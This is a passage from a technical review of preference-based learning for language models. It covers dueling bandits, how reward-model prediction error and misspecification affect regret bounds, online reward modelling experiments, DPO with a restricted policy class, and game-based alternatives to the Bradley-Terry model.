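That step doesn't work for noisy comparisons. If a network fits every win and loss, the bound limits the total prediction error to order $\log T$, so the learner would have to predict almost every duel correctly in advance. No predictor can do this when the better response wins only 73% of the time. Even the true function would have a total loss of about 98,000 over a million rounds under Deb and colleagues' loss, which is half the squared error on labels of 0 and 1. If no network can fit the noise, the bound's last term is about that large and grows linearly with $T$. Deb and colleagues also prove a version for the logistic loss that reward models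 use, but it requires every label to lie strictly between 0 and 1, which excludes wins and losses.

The algorithms did well in experiments on six classification datasets, where the reward was 1 for choosing the correct class and 0 otherwise. Every 500 rounds, the researchers increased the share of examples from the class that the network had predicted worst. Averaged over 20 runs, the version with the logistic loss beat four other neural bandit algorithms on every dataset. The networks had only 100 hidden units and did not use the random term from the proof. The rewards also had no noise, so these experiments tested an easier problem than learning from inconsistent annotators. The researchers reported regret, not prediction error.

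Deb and colleagues also show that the regret bounds for two of the competing algorithms, NeuralUCB and NeuralTS, can grow linearly with $T$. A linear bound doesn't guarantee that the algorithms learn, though they may still learn on ordinary datasets.

*Neural Variance-aware Dueling Bandits with Deep Representation and Shallow Exploration* (Oh, Park and Paik, 2026) proves sublinear regret for networks whose width is at least of order $T^6$, whereas earlier work required $T^{14}$. For $T = 1{,}000$ rounds, this lowers the required width from $10^{42}$ to $10^{18}$ units per layer, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. The paper reports state-of-the-art results on synthetic and real-world tasks, but no computer could train a network that wide, so the theorem can't explain those results.

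### Accurate probabilities as well as correct rankings

Researchers often judge a reward model by its accuracy, the share of comparisons in which it scores the preferred response higher. Regression oracles must also predict how often each response wins.

A modified game of rock-paper-scissors shows why the difference matters. Suppose rock always beats scissors, but scissors beats paper and paper beats rock only 60% of the time each. A network that predicts all three wins with certainty, as in the usual game, still ranks every pair correctly. Given its predictions, MinMaxDB can play all three actions equally often. An opponent who always plays rock then wins 63% of duels, so the regret grows linearly if the predictions never improve. The learner should play paper 71% of the time and the other two 14% each, but it can work this out only from accurate probabilities.

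The sizes of the reward gaps also matter under the KL-regularised objective. At $\beta = 0.1$, an error of 0.3 in a gap changes the ratio of the two responses' probabilities by a factor of about 20.

Chen and colleagues explain that nearly accurate win probabilities can still give inaccurate reward estimates where the logistic curve is nearly flat. For two equally good responses, overestimating the win probability by half a percentage point adds 0.02 to the estimated reward gap. If the true gap is 5, the same overestimate adds about 1.4.

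### Reward models that learn online

The easiest case for an online reward model is when most of the network stays fixed. In *Provably Efficient RLHF Pipeline*, Li, Qian and colleagues (2025) learn only a linear reward on top of features from an existing language model. They call a later version of the method one-pass reward modelling because it processes each comparison once and then discards it.

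Let $z_t$ be the difference between the features of the two responses, and let $y_t$ be 1 if the first one won and 0 otherwise. Apart from a step that keeps the parameters within a fixed range, the update has the form

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\, \mathcal{H}_t^{-1}\,\big(\sigma(\langle z_t,\theta_t\rangle) - y_t\big)\, z_t,$$

where the matrix $\mathcal{H}_t$ adds up the curvature of the loss at past comparisons. If the model gave the first response a 73% chance, a loss moves the parameters 2.7 times as far as a win, in the opposite direction. The matrix makes the steps smaller in directions about which the learner already has a lot of data.

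Refitting by maximum likelihood after every round takes time of order $T^2\log T$ over the whole run, whereas this method takes time of order $T$ and uses a fixed amount of memory. Its regret while the model is in use is of order $d\sqrt{\kappa T}$, up to logarithmic factors. Li and colleagues tested the method with Llama-3-8B-Instruct on a public preference dataset and reported the reward model's accuracy and loss. The problem is convex, so an efficient method can fit it. However, the theorem assumes that the true reward is linear in the fixed features, which a low loss on this dataset can't establish.

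Other researchers use a network to represent uncertainty about the reward. In *Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues, 2024), an agent fitted a reward model while choosing which comparisons to request. The best version used a form of Thompson sampling and needed far fewer queries than the alternatives. The language model that wrote the responses stayed fixed.

Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, updated both models. They started from a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model and used 200,000 training prompts in batches of 64. They simulated the human raters with a larger reward model, based on Gemini 1.5 Pro, and sampled each answer from a Bradley-Terry model.

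For each prompt, the algorithm does the following:

1. It samples 16 responses from the current language model, which form 120 pairs.
2. It predicts each pair's win probability with 100 small networks that share the reward model's main layers.
3. It asks for a comparison of the pair on which these predictions vary most.

After each batch, the algorithm updates the main reward model, the small networks and the language model. Its query rule is similar to AURORA's, but it uses the variance among 100 trained networks instead of the largest disagreement in a confidence set. This variance is easy to compute, but the networks can leave out other functions that fit the data, including the true one.

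With fewer than 20,000 comparisons, the method matched the win rate that a standard offline pipeline reached with 200,000. Each update started from the previous network, so any harm from warm starts was too small to cancel the gain. Asghari and colleagues also predict a thousandfold gain at a million comparisons by extending two fitted curves. Testing that prediction would require a billion comparisons for the offline method.

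Asghari and colleagues found that in online training, the performance of earlier algorithms "tanks" after some number of batches. They fixed this by adding a small positive constant to the signal that trains the language model, without changing how the reward model learns. This suggests that the policy update was at least partly responsible, so an accurate regression oracle alone might not have prevented the collapse.

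The study measures success by the win rate against the initial model on 1,000 held-out prompts, as judged by the same simulator. It doesn't report how far the reward model's predictions were from the simulator's probabilities. That would have been easy to compute, because the simulator calculates an exact win probability for every pair it judges.

### How much error the bound tolerates

If the average excess squared error per round is $e = \mathrm{Reg}_{\mathrm{Sq}}(T)/T$, the bound of Saha and Krishnamurthy for MinMaxDB becomes

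$$\frac{R_T^{\mathrm{BR}}}{T} \le \sqrt{5K e}.$$

The maximum regret per round is 1, and an error of 0.1 in the advantage is an error of five percentage points in the win probability. The second column of the table gives the typical (root-mean-square) error.

| Average excess squared error | Typical error in win probability | Regret bound, 4 actions | Regret bound, 16 actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 11 points | 1.00 | over 1 |
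| 0.01 | 5 points | 0.45 | 0.89 |
| 0.001 | 1.6 points | 0.14 | 0.28 |
| 0.0001 | 0.5 points | 0.045 | 0.089 |

An error of five percentage points would be respectable for a reward model, but with four actions it guarantees only that the best opponent wins at most 72% of duels. Reducing the squared error to 0.001 lowers that limit to 57%. The regret bound scales with the square root of the squared error, so halving the bound requires cutting the squared error to a quarter.

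The actual regret can be much smaller than the bound. In the earlier two-action example with $\gamma = 200$, the predicted advantage of A was 0.4 and the learner played B 5% of the time. Suppose the true advantage is 0.3. The squared error is then 0.01 on duels between A and B, but these make up only 9.5% of rounds, so the average squared error is 0.00095. The bound on the regret per round is 0.097, while the actual regret is 0.015.

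### Estimating the error of a trained network

The simplest check is to record the network's prediction for each duel before training on the result. The duels must be the ones that the learner actually chooses, because accuracy on a fixed test set may say little about them. If $\hat y$ is the predicted advantage, $f^*$ the true one and $y$ the result (1 or −1), then

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(y-\hat y)^2\big] = \underbrace{1-(f^*)^2}_{\text{noise}} + \underbrace{(\hat y-f^*)^2}_{\text{error}}.$$

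For a response that wins 73% of the time, noise contributes 0.79 to the expected loss. A measured loss of 0.80 could therefore come from a network with an error of 0.01, but the loss alone doesn't show how much of it is noise.

The oracle's regret is its loss minus the loss of the best function in hindsight. That function is unknown, and finding it is the same optimisation problem that the oracle was supposed to solve. Training another network on the full stream gives a function $g$ in the class. The oracle's loss minus the loss of $g$ is only a lower bound on the regret, because a better function may exist that training didn't find. This method can therefore show that an oracle is bad but can't certify that it is good.

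The choice of class causes another problem. If some network in the class can fit every label, the best loss in hindsight is zero. In the example, even a learner that predicted the true probabilities in every round would then have an excess loss of 0.79 per round, and MinMaxDB's bound would be useless. The proof needs only the squared distance between the predictions and the true function to be small, so that distance is more useful to measure than excess loss.

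One can estimate this distance without knowing $f^*$ by asking two independent annotators about the same pair. If $y$ and $y'$ are their answers, the noise cancels on average:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(y-\hat y)(y'-\hat y)\big] = (f^*-\hat y)^2.$$

The estimate is unbiased but needs a lot of data. With win probabilities around 73%, measuring an average error of 0.01 with a standard error of 0.005 takes about 25,000 pairs, each judged twice. Measuring an error of 0.001 with a standard error of 0.0005 takes about 2.5 million. Showing that one model predicts better than another takes much less data, because the same noise affects both. If a rival model predicts the true probabilities and the current one is off by 0.1 in every advantage, measuring the difference in their losses with a standard error of 0.005 takes about 1,300 comparisons.

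Simulated raters remove the noise problem, since the experimenter knows the true probability for each pair. With four candidate responses per prompt, the six pairwise probabilities also determine the best-response regret, so an experiment could record both the oracle's error and the learner's regret. If the error were 0.01 and the regret 0.02, the algorithm would be working well, and the guarantee, a regret bound of 0.45, would be weak. If the regret stayed near 0.4 at the same error, the algorithm would be failing even though its regret was within the bound.

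## When the true preferences lie outside the class

Even a perfectly trained network makes systematic errors if no setting of its weights reproduces the annotators' preferences. The guarantees in earlier sections exclude this case by assuming realizability, though the exact assumption varies among them.

### Four kinds of realizability

| What the class must contain | Algorithms that need it | Example that breaks it |
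|---|---|---|
| The preference function | PbOP, MinMaxDB | Annotators favour whichever response they see first. |
| A reward function that explains the preferences through a known curve | P2R, PR-LSVI, FGTS.CDB | Preferences are cyclic, or the annotators have opposed tastes. |
| The optimal policy | DPO, XPO | Training can only make responses longer or shorter, and the best length is in the middle. |
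| The transitions or value functions | PbOP, PR-LSVI | Rewards are linear in the state, but the best future reward is not. |

Realizability of the preference function is the weakest assumption about annotators. Saha and Krishnamurthy allow a new preference matrix in every round and require only that the average matrix for each context is in the class, so annotators may disagree with each other. But every function in the class must be consistent, meaning that the chance that $a$ beats $b$ and the chance that $b$ beats $a$ add up to 1. Suppose two responses are equally good and annotators pick the one they see first 60% of the time. Then each response wins 60% of the duels in which it comes first, which no consistent function can predict. Showing the responses in random order solves this, because each then wins half the time.

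Value functions can fall outside a class even when the rewards are in it. Suppose the state is a number $s$ between −1 and 1, and at the last step the agent chooses between an action with reward $s$ and one with reward $-s$. Both rewards are linear in $s$, but the best achievable reward is $|s|$. The closest linear function is the constant 1/2, which is off by 1/2 at −1, 0 and 1.

### Annotators with opposed tastes

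Suppose 70% of annotators give A, B and C rewards of 4, 2 and 0, and the other 30% give them 0, 2 and 4. Each group follows a Bradley-Terry model, but the whole pool doesn't. Across the pool, A beats B 65% of the time and B beats C equally often. A Bradley-Terry model would then require A to beat C 78% of the time, but it does so only 69% of the time.

Two groups of annotators can produce a preference cycle. In the next example, 40% of annotators strongly prefer A to B and B to C, with a reward gap of 5 each time. The other 60% mildly prefer C to B and B to A, with gaps of 1.39.

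| Duel | First group (40%) | Second group (60%) | Whole pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| A beats B | 99% | 20% | 52% |
| B beats C | 99% | 20% | 52% |
| A beats C | over 99% | 6% | 44% |

The pool prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A.

The ranking from a Bradley-Terry model fitted to this pool depends on which duels are in the dataset. The best fit ranks A first if the dataset has only A–B and B–C duels, but C first if all three pairs are equally common. More data with the same mix of pairs doesn't change either ranking. If each annotator's group is known, including it in the context makes the Bradley-Terry model exact for each group, but someone still has to decide which group's taste the model should follow.

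*Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* (Ye, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) cites evidence that human choices can be intransitive and argues that the problem is worse when a dataset pools diverse groups. It also notes that the Bradley-Terry models trained in practice are only about 70% accurate. That accuracy is weak evidence of misspecification, because even the true rewards would predict only 70% of choices if every pair had a reward gap of 0.85.

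### What a small error costs

For numerical rewards, Foster and Rakhlin assume that some function in the class is within $\varepsilon$, the misspecification level, of the true average reward for every context and action. They prove that this misspecification adds a term of order $\varepsilon\sqrt{K}\,T$ to SquareCB's regret if the learner accounts for $\varepsilon$ when choosing $\gamma$. The benchmark includes policies that no function in the class would produce.

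A short calculation extends this to duels and MinMaxDB. Let $\bar f$ be a function in the class whose advantages are all within $\varepsilon$ of the true ones. The result $y$ of a duel is 1 or −1 and has mean $f^*$, so any prediction $\hat y$ made before the duel satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat y-y)^2-(\bar f-y)^2\big] = (\hat y-f^*)^2-(\bar f-f^*)^2.$$

The oracle's guarantee limits the sum of the left side to $\mathrm{Reg}_{\mathrm{Sq}}(T)$, so the total squared error of the predictions is at most $\mathrm{Reg}_{\mathrm{Sq}}(T)+\varepsilon^2T$. Using this in the per-round inequality for MinMaxDB gives

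$$R_T^{\mathrm{BR}} \le \frac{5KT}{\gamma}+\frac{\gamma}{4}\big(\mathrm{Reg}_{\mathrm{Sq}}(T)+\varepsilon^2T\big),$$

and the best choice of $\gamma$ gives

$$R_T^{\mathrm{BR}} \le \sqrt{5KT\big(\mathrm{Reg}_{\mathrm{Sq}}(T)+\varepsilon^2T\big)} \le \sqrt{5KT\,\mathrm{Reg}_{\mathrm{Sq}}(T)}+\varepsilon\sqrt{5K}\,T.$$

With four actions, 10,000 rounds, an oracle regret of 20 and $\varepsilon = 0.05$ (an error of 2.5 percentage points in a win probability), learning contributes about 2,000 to the last expression and misspecification about 2,200. The tighter bound in the middle is 3,000, or 0.30 per round.

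If the oracle regret stays at 20 over a million rounds, the learning term falls to 0.02 per round, but the misspecification term stays at 0.22. A learner who knew $\bar f$ could play the equilibrium of $\bar f$'s preference matrix and lose at most 0.05 per round. The bound without that knowledge is larger because the learner has to rely on predictions trained on its own duels.

Some loss of this kind is unavoidable. *Adapting to Misspecification in Contextual Bandits* (2021) cites a lower bound of order $d\sqrt{T}+\varepsilon\sqrt{d}\,T$ for linear contextual bandits with $d$ features. But the loss on a particular problem can be much smaller than the bound. The closest Bradley-Terry function to the cyclic pool has an error of 0.066 in its advantages, which makes the penalty term 0.26 per round for three actions. That function ranks C first, and a learner that always plays C has a regret of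 only 0.035 per round against the best opponent, which plays B.

### When the learner doesn't know the misspecification level

The best $\gamma$ depends on $\varepsilon$. In the example with four actions, it levels off at about 179 in long runs, so the learner keeps playing every action at least 1% of the time. If $\gamma$ is instead set by assuming realizability, it keeps growing, because under that assumption the learner's predictions would keep improving. After a million rounds, $\gamma$ would be 2,000 and the regret bound would be 1.27 million, which is more than the maximum possible regret.

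The learner can't easily estimate $\varepsilon$ from its prediction errors. A misspecification level of 0.05 adds at most 0.0025 to the expected squared loss, much less than the noise in duel results. According to *Adapting to Misspecification in Contextual Bandits*, earlier methods needed to know $\varepsilon$ in advance, and simple schemes such as starting with a small guess and doubling it run into difficulties.

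The same paper replaces the largest error over all inputs with an average over the inputs that occur. Suppose the class is exact on 99% of prompts but has an error of 0.5 on the rest. The largest error is 0.5, which makes the bound for four actions useless, but the root-mean-square error is only 0.05, as in the earlier example. The calculation for duels uses only the squared errors on the pairs the learner plays, so it also works with this average.

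A learner that doesn't know $\varepsilon$ can run several copies of an algorithm with different guesses for it and give more rounds to the copies that do better. If rewards are numerical, the learner can compare the copies' average rewards, but in duels a copy's win rate also depends on its opponents, so the learner would have to match the copies against each other.

A further problem with batch regression is that the best fit in a misspecified class depends on which actions the learner played in the last epoch, so a new policy can change the fit even with plenty of data. *Adapting to Misspecification in Contextual Bandits with Offline Regression Oracles* (2021) shows FALCON+, a variant of FALCON, failing on a simple problem with two actions and nonlinear rewards.

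Qin and Zhang prove a bound for their own batch method with numerical rewards. Up to logarithmic factors, the regret is of order

$$\sqrt{DT\log(|\mathcal{F}|/\delta)}+\varepsilon\sqrt{D}\,T,$$

where $D$ measures how hard exploration is. It equals $K$ for a short list of actions and $1/h$ for smoothed regret. Ignoring constants, $\varepsilon = 0.05$ costs 0.1 per round with four actions but 0.5 per round when the benchmark is roughly the best 1% of the reference policy's responses. This method also needs to know the misspecification level in order to set $\gamma$.

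Corrupted data is a separate case. If an adversary can change the rewards in at most $N$ rounds, the regret is of order $\sqrt{DT(N+\log|\mathcal{F}|)}$. With four actions, a million rounds and the class of $2^{100}$ networks, 1,000 corrupted rounds increase the regret from about 17,000 to 65,000, again ignoring constants. A few careless or malicious ratings therefore do less harm than a systematic error in every round.

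### DPO when the policy class is too small

DPO has no separate reward model, so a limit on the policy is also a limit on the rewards it can represent. Suppose responses A, B and C have lengths 0, 1 and 2 and true rewards 0, 1 and −2, and the reference policy picks each a third of the time. Training can change only one number $\theta$, which makes long responses more or less likely:

$$\pi_\theta(a) \propto \exp\big(\theta\cdot\text{length}(a)/\beta\big).$$

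The implied reward is then $\theta$ times the length, so it can rank the shortest or the longest response first, but never B. The table shows the results for $\beta = 0.1$ and unlimited comparisons from annotators who follow the true Bradley-Terry model.

| Policy | A | B | C | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 33% | 33% | 33% | −0.33 |
| Best KL-regularised policy of any kind | under 0.01% | over 99.99% | under 0.01% | 1.00 |
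| Best KL-regularised policy in the class | 75% | 20% | 5% | 0.09 |
| DPO on A–B duels only | under 0.01% | under 0.01% | over 99.99% | −2.00 |
| DPO on all three pairs equally often | 99.9% | 0.1% | under 0.01% | 0.00 |

With only A–B duels, DPO correctly learns that B's reward is 1 higher than A's. Fitting this difference within the policy class raises the probability of C, the worst response, so the trained policy is much worse than the reference policy. With all three pairs, the trained policy chooses A almost every time. DPO misses the best policy in the class because its loss measures how well the implied rewards predict the comparisons, not how much reward the policy earns.

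If the data included all three pairs, a separate reward model could learn the three rewards exactly, and an RL oracle restricted to the same policy class would then find the policy in the third row. Online comparisons would correct the worst mistake. Once the policy produces C, C usually loses its duels against the reference policy's responses, which pushes $\theta$ below zero. But exploration cannot make any policy in this class favour B, and XPO's guarantee doesn't apply because the optimal policy is outside the class.

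### A barrier to learning without realizability

An agnostic algorithm assumes nothing about how preferences arise and tries to do as well as the best policy in a given set $\Pi$. Dudík and colleagues give three agnostic algorithms. SparringEXP4.P has regret of order $\sqrt{T}$ but isn't oracle-efficient, while the other two are oracle-efficient but learn more slowly. Saha and Krishnamurthy ask whether an agnostic algorithm can be oracle-efficient and still achieve the $\sqrt{T}$ rate.

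For numerical rewards, ILOVETOCONBANDITS does both. Its proof relies on estimates of every policy's regret that are accurate to within a factor of two and a small margin:

$$\mathrm{Reg}(\pi) \le 2\,\widehat{\mathrm{Reg}}_t(\pi)+\frac{c}{\sqrt t}, \qquad \widehat{\mathrm{Reg}}_t(\pi) \le 2\,\mathrm{Reg}(\pi)+\frac{c}{\sqrt t},$$

where $c$ grows at most logarithmically with $t$. According to Saha and Krishnamurthy, all oracle-efficient agnostic algorithms for ordinary contextual bandits use claims of this kind.

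For duels, the natural definition of a policy's regret is the largest average advantage that any policy in $\Pi$ has over it. Saha and Krishnamurthy show that accurate estimates of this quantity can be too expensive. Their example has no contexts and three actions with the preference matrix

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 & 0\\ -1 & 0 & \Delta\\ 0 & -\Delta & 0\end{pmatrix}.$$

Action 1 always beats action 2 and ties with action 3. Action 2 has a small advantage $\Delta$ over action 3, so action 3 has a regret of $\Delta$. Only duels between actions 2 and 3 can measure $\Delta$. Each of these duels incurs a regret of 1/2, because action 1 has an advantage of 1 over action 2 and 0 over action 3.

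Now consider $\Delta = c/\sqrt T$ and $\Delta = 8c/\sqrt T$. After $T$ rounds, the two inequalities require the estimate for action 3 to be at most $3c/\sqrt T$ in the first case and at least $3.5c/\sqrt T$ in the second. The estimate would therefore distinguish the two cases. This takes on the order of $T/c^2$ duels, so the regret is linear in $T$ up to logarithmic factors.

For a million rounds and $c = 1$, the two values of $\Delta$ are 0.001 and 0.008. Separating them by four standard errors takes about 330,000 duels between actions 2 and 3, which add up to a total regret of about 160,000.

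The result does not rule out an efficient agnostic algorithm. A learner could play action 1, which has no regret, and never find out how good action 3 is. Saha and Krishnamurthy call the result "a somewhat weak form of hardness" because it blocks one intermediate step of a proof. They conclude that an algorithm for duels would probably need a fundamentally different technique, and they leave the question open.

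### Replacing the reward with a game

Dropping the Bradley-Terry assumption removes the need for a single ranking. For the cyclic pool, the von Neumann winner is a mixture that selects B 65% of the time and A and C about 17% each. No response is preferred to this mixture more than half the time. B is the compromise because neither group ranks it last.

Ye and colleagues add the KL penalty and define a game between two policies:

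$$J_\beta(\pi,\pi') = \mathbb{E}\big[P^*(a\succ a')\big]-\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})+\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi'\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

The first policy produces $a$ and maximizes $J_\beta$, while the second produces $a'$ and minimizes it. The game has a unique equilibrium, in which both players use the same policy. The class must still contain the true preference function $P^*$, so this approach avoids only misspecification from the reward model.

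The computation becomes harder because the closed form for the Bradley-Terry model no longer applies. The learner has to solve for an equilibrium, as in greedy sampling with general preferences. Ye and colleagues assume an oracle that returns this equilibrium for any preference function.

Ye and colleagues' offline algorithm also searches a confidence set. It chooses the policy that does best when both the opponent and the preference function are as unfavourable as possible. The bound requires data that cover the equilibrium policy against every opponent. They doubt that a fixed dataset can provide this coverage for a language model, and cite a training run in which the ratio of a response's new probability to its old one averaged more than $e^{25}$, about 72 billion.

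The online algorithm has two players. The main player fits a preference function by maximum likelihood and plays that function's equilibrium. The second player, called the enhancer, chooses the policy whose win rate against the main player is most uncertain. The number of rounds is about twice the eluder coefficient, which is related to the eluder dimension. If this coefficient is 10 and the class has $2^{100}$ functions, the theorem requires 20 rounds of about 2.7 million comparisons each to get within 0.1 of the equilibrium value.

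For neural networks, Ye and colleagues replace both steps with approximations. The main player uses self-play IPO, a training method similar to DPO. It draws two responses from the current policy, uses the fitted preference model to pick a winner $a^+$ and a loser $a^-$, and minimises the average of

$$\left(\log\frac{\pi(a^+)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a^+)}-\log\frac{\pi(a^-)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a^-)}-\frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2.$$

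If $a$ beats $a'$ with probability $p$, the average loss for this pair is lowest when the gap between their log-ratios is $(p-\tfrac12)/\beta$. When preferences are cyclic, no policy can match all these gaps. The least-squares solution averages over opponents, which gives the same equilibrium condition as in greedy sampling.

The enhancer replaces the most uncertain policy with a small tournament among four responses drawn from the main player's policy, and keeps the winner. The tournament makes the second response better on average but doesn't measure uncertainty. Its result can also be arbitrary when preferences are cyclic. In the cyclic pool, if the majority decides every duel, the response that sits out the first duel always wins. Comparing every pair avoids this but takes 120 predictions for 16 responses, whereas a reward model needs only 16 scores.

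Ye and colleagues trained a general preference model with the same base model and data as a Bradley-Terry reward model to test whether the general model predicts better. The table shows how often each picked the better response on RewardBench, a benchmark for reward models.

| Base model | Type | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | Bradley-Terry | 95.0% | 40.8% | 81.2% | 74.2% |
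| Gemma 2B | General preference | 96.0% | 40.5% | 82.8% | 80.7% |
| Llama 3 8B | Bradley-Terry | 99.4% | 65.0% | 87.7% | 87.8% |
| Llama 3 8B | General preference | 98.9% | 65.2% | 89.5% | 94.8% |

The general model scored about 7 points higher on reasoning and nearly 2 points higher on safety, with little difference on chat. The reasoning tasks were mathematics and coding, where a correct answer should beat any incorrect one, so cyclic preferences probably don't explain the gain there. The general model also takes both responses as input together, so it can compare them step by step, while the reward model scores each one separately.

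Ye and colleagues then trained a 7-billion-parameter model for three iterations with the online method, using a preference model based on Llama 3 8B as the annotator. The trained model won 78% of comparisons against a model trained with IPO on a fixed dataset, and its win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 17.7%, compared with 9.4% for the IPO model. Both methods use general preferences, so this gain comes from collecting new data during training. The closest test of dropping the Bradley-Terry assumption is the comparison between the two offline methods, IPO and DPO. IPO won 59% of comparisons against DPO, but their win rates on AlpacaEval 2 were almost identical (9.36% and 9.33%).
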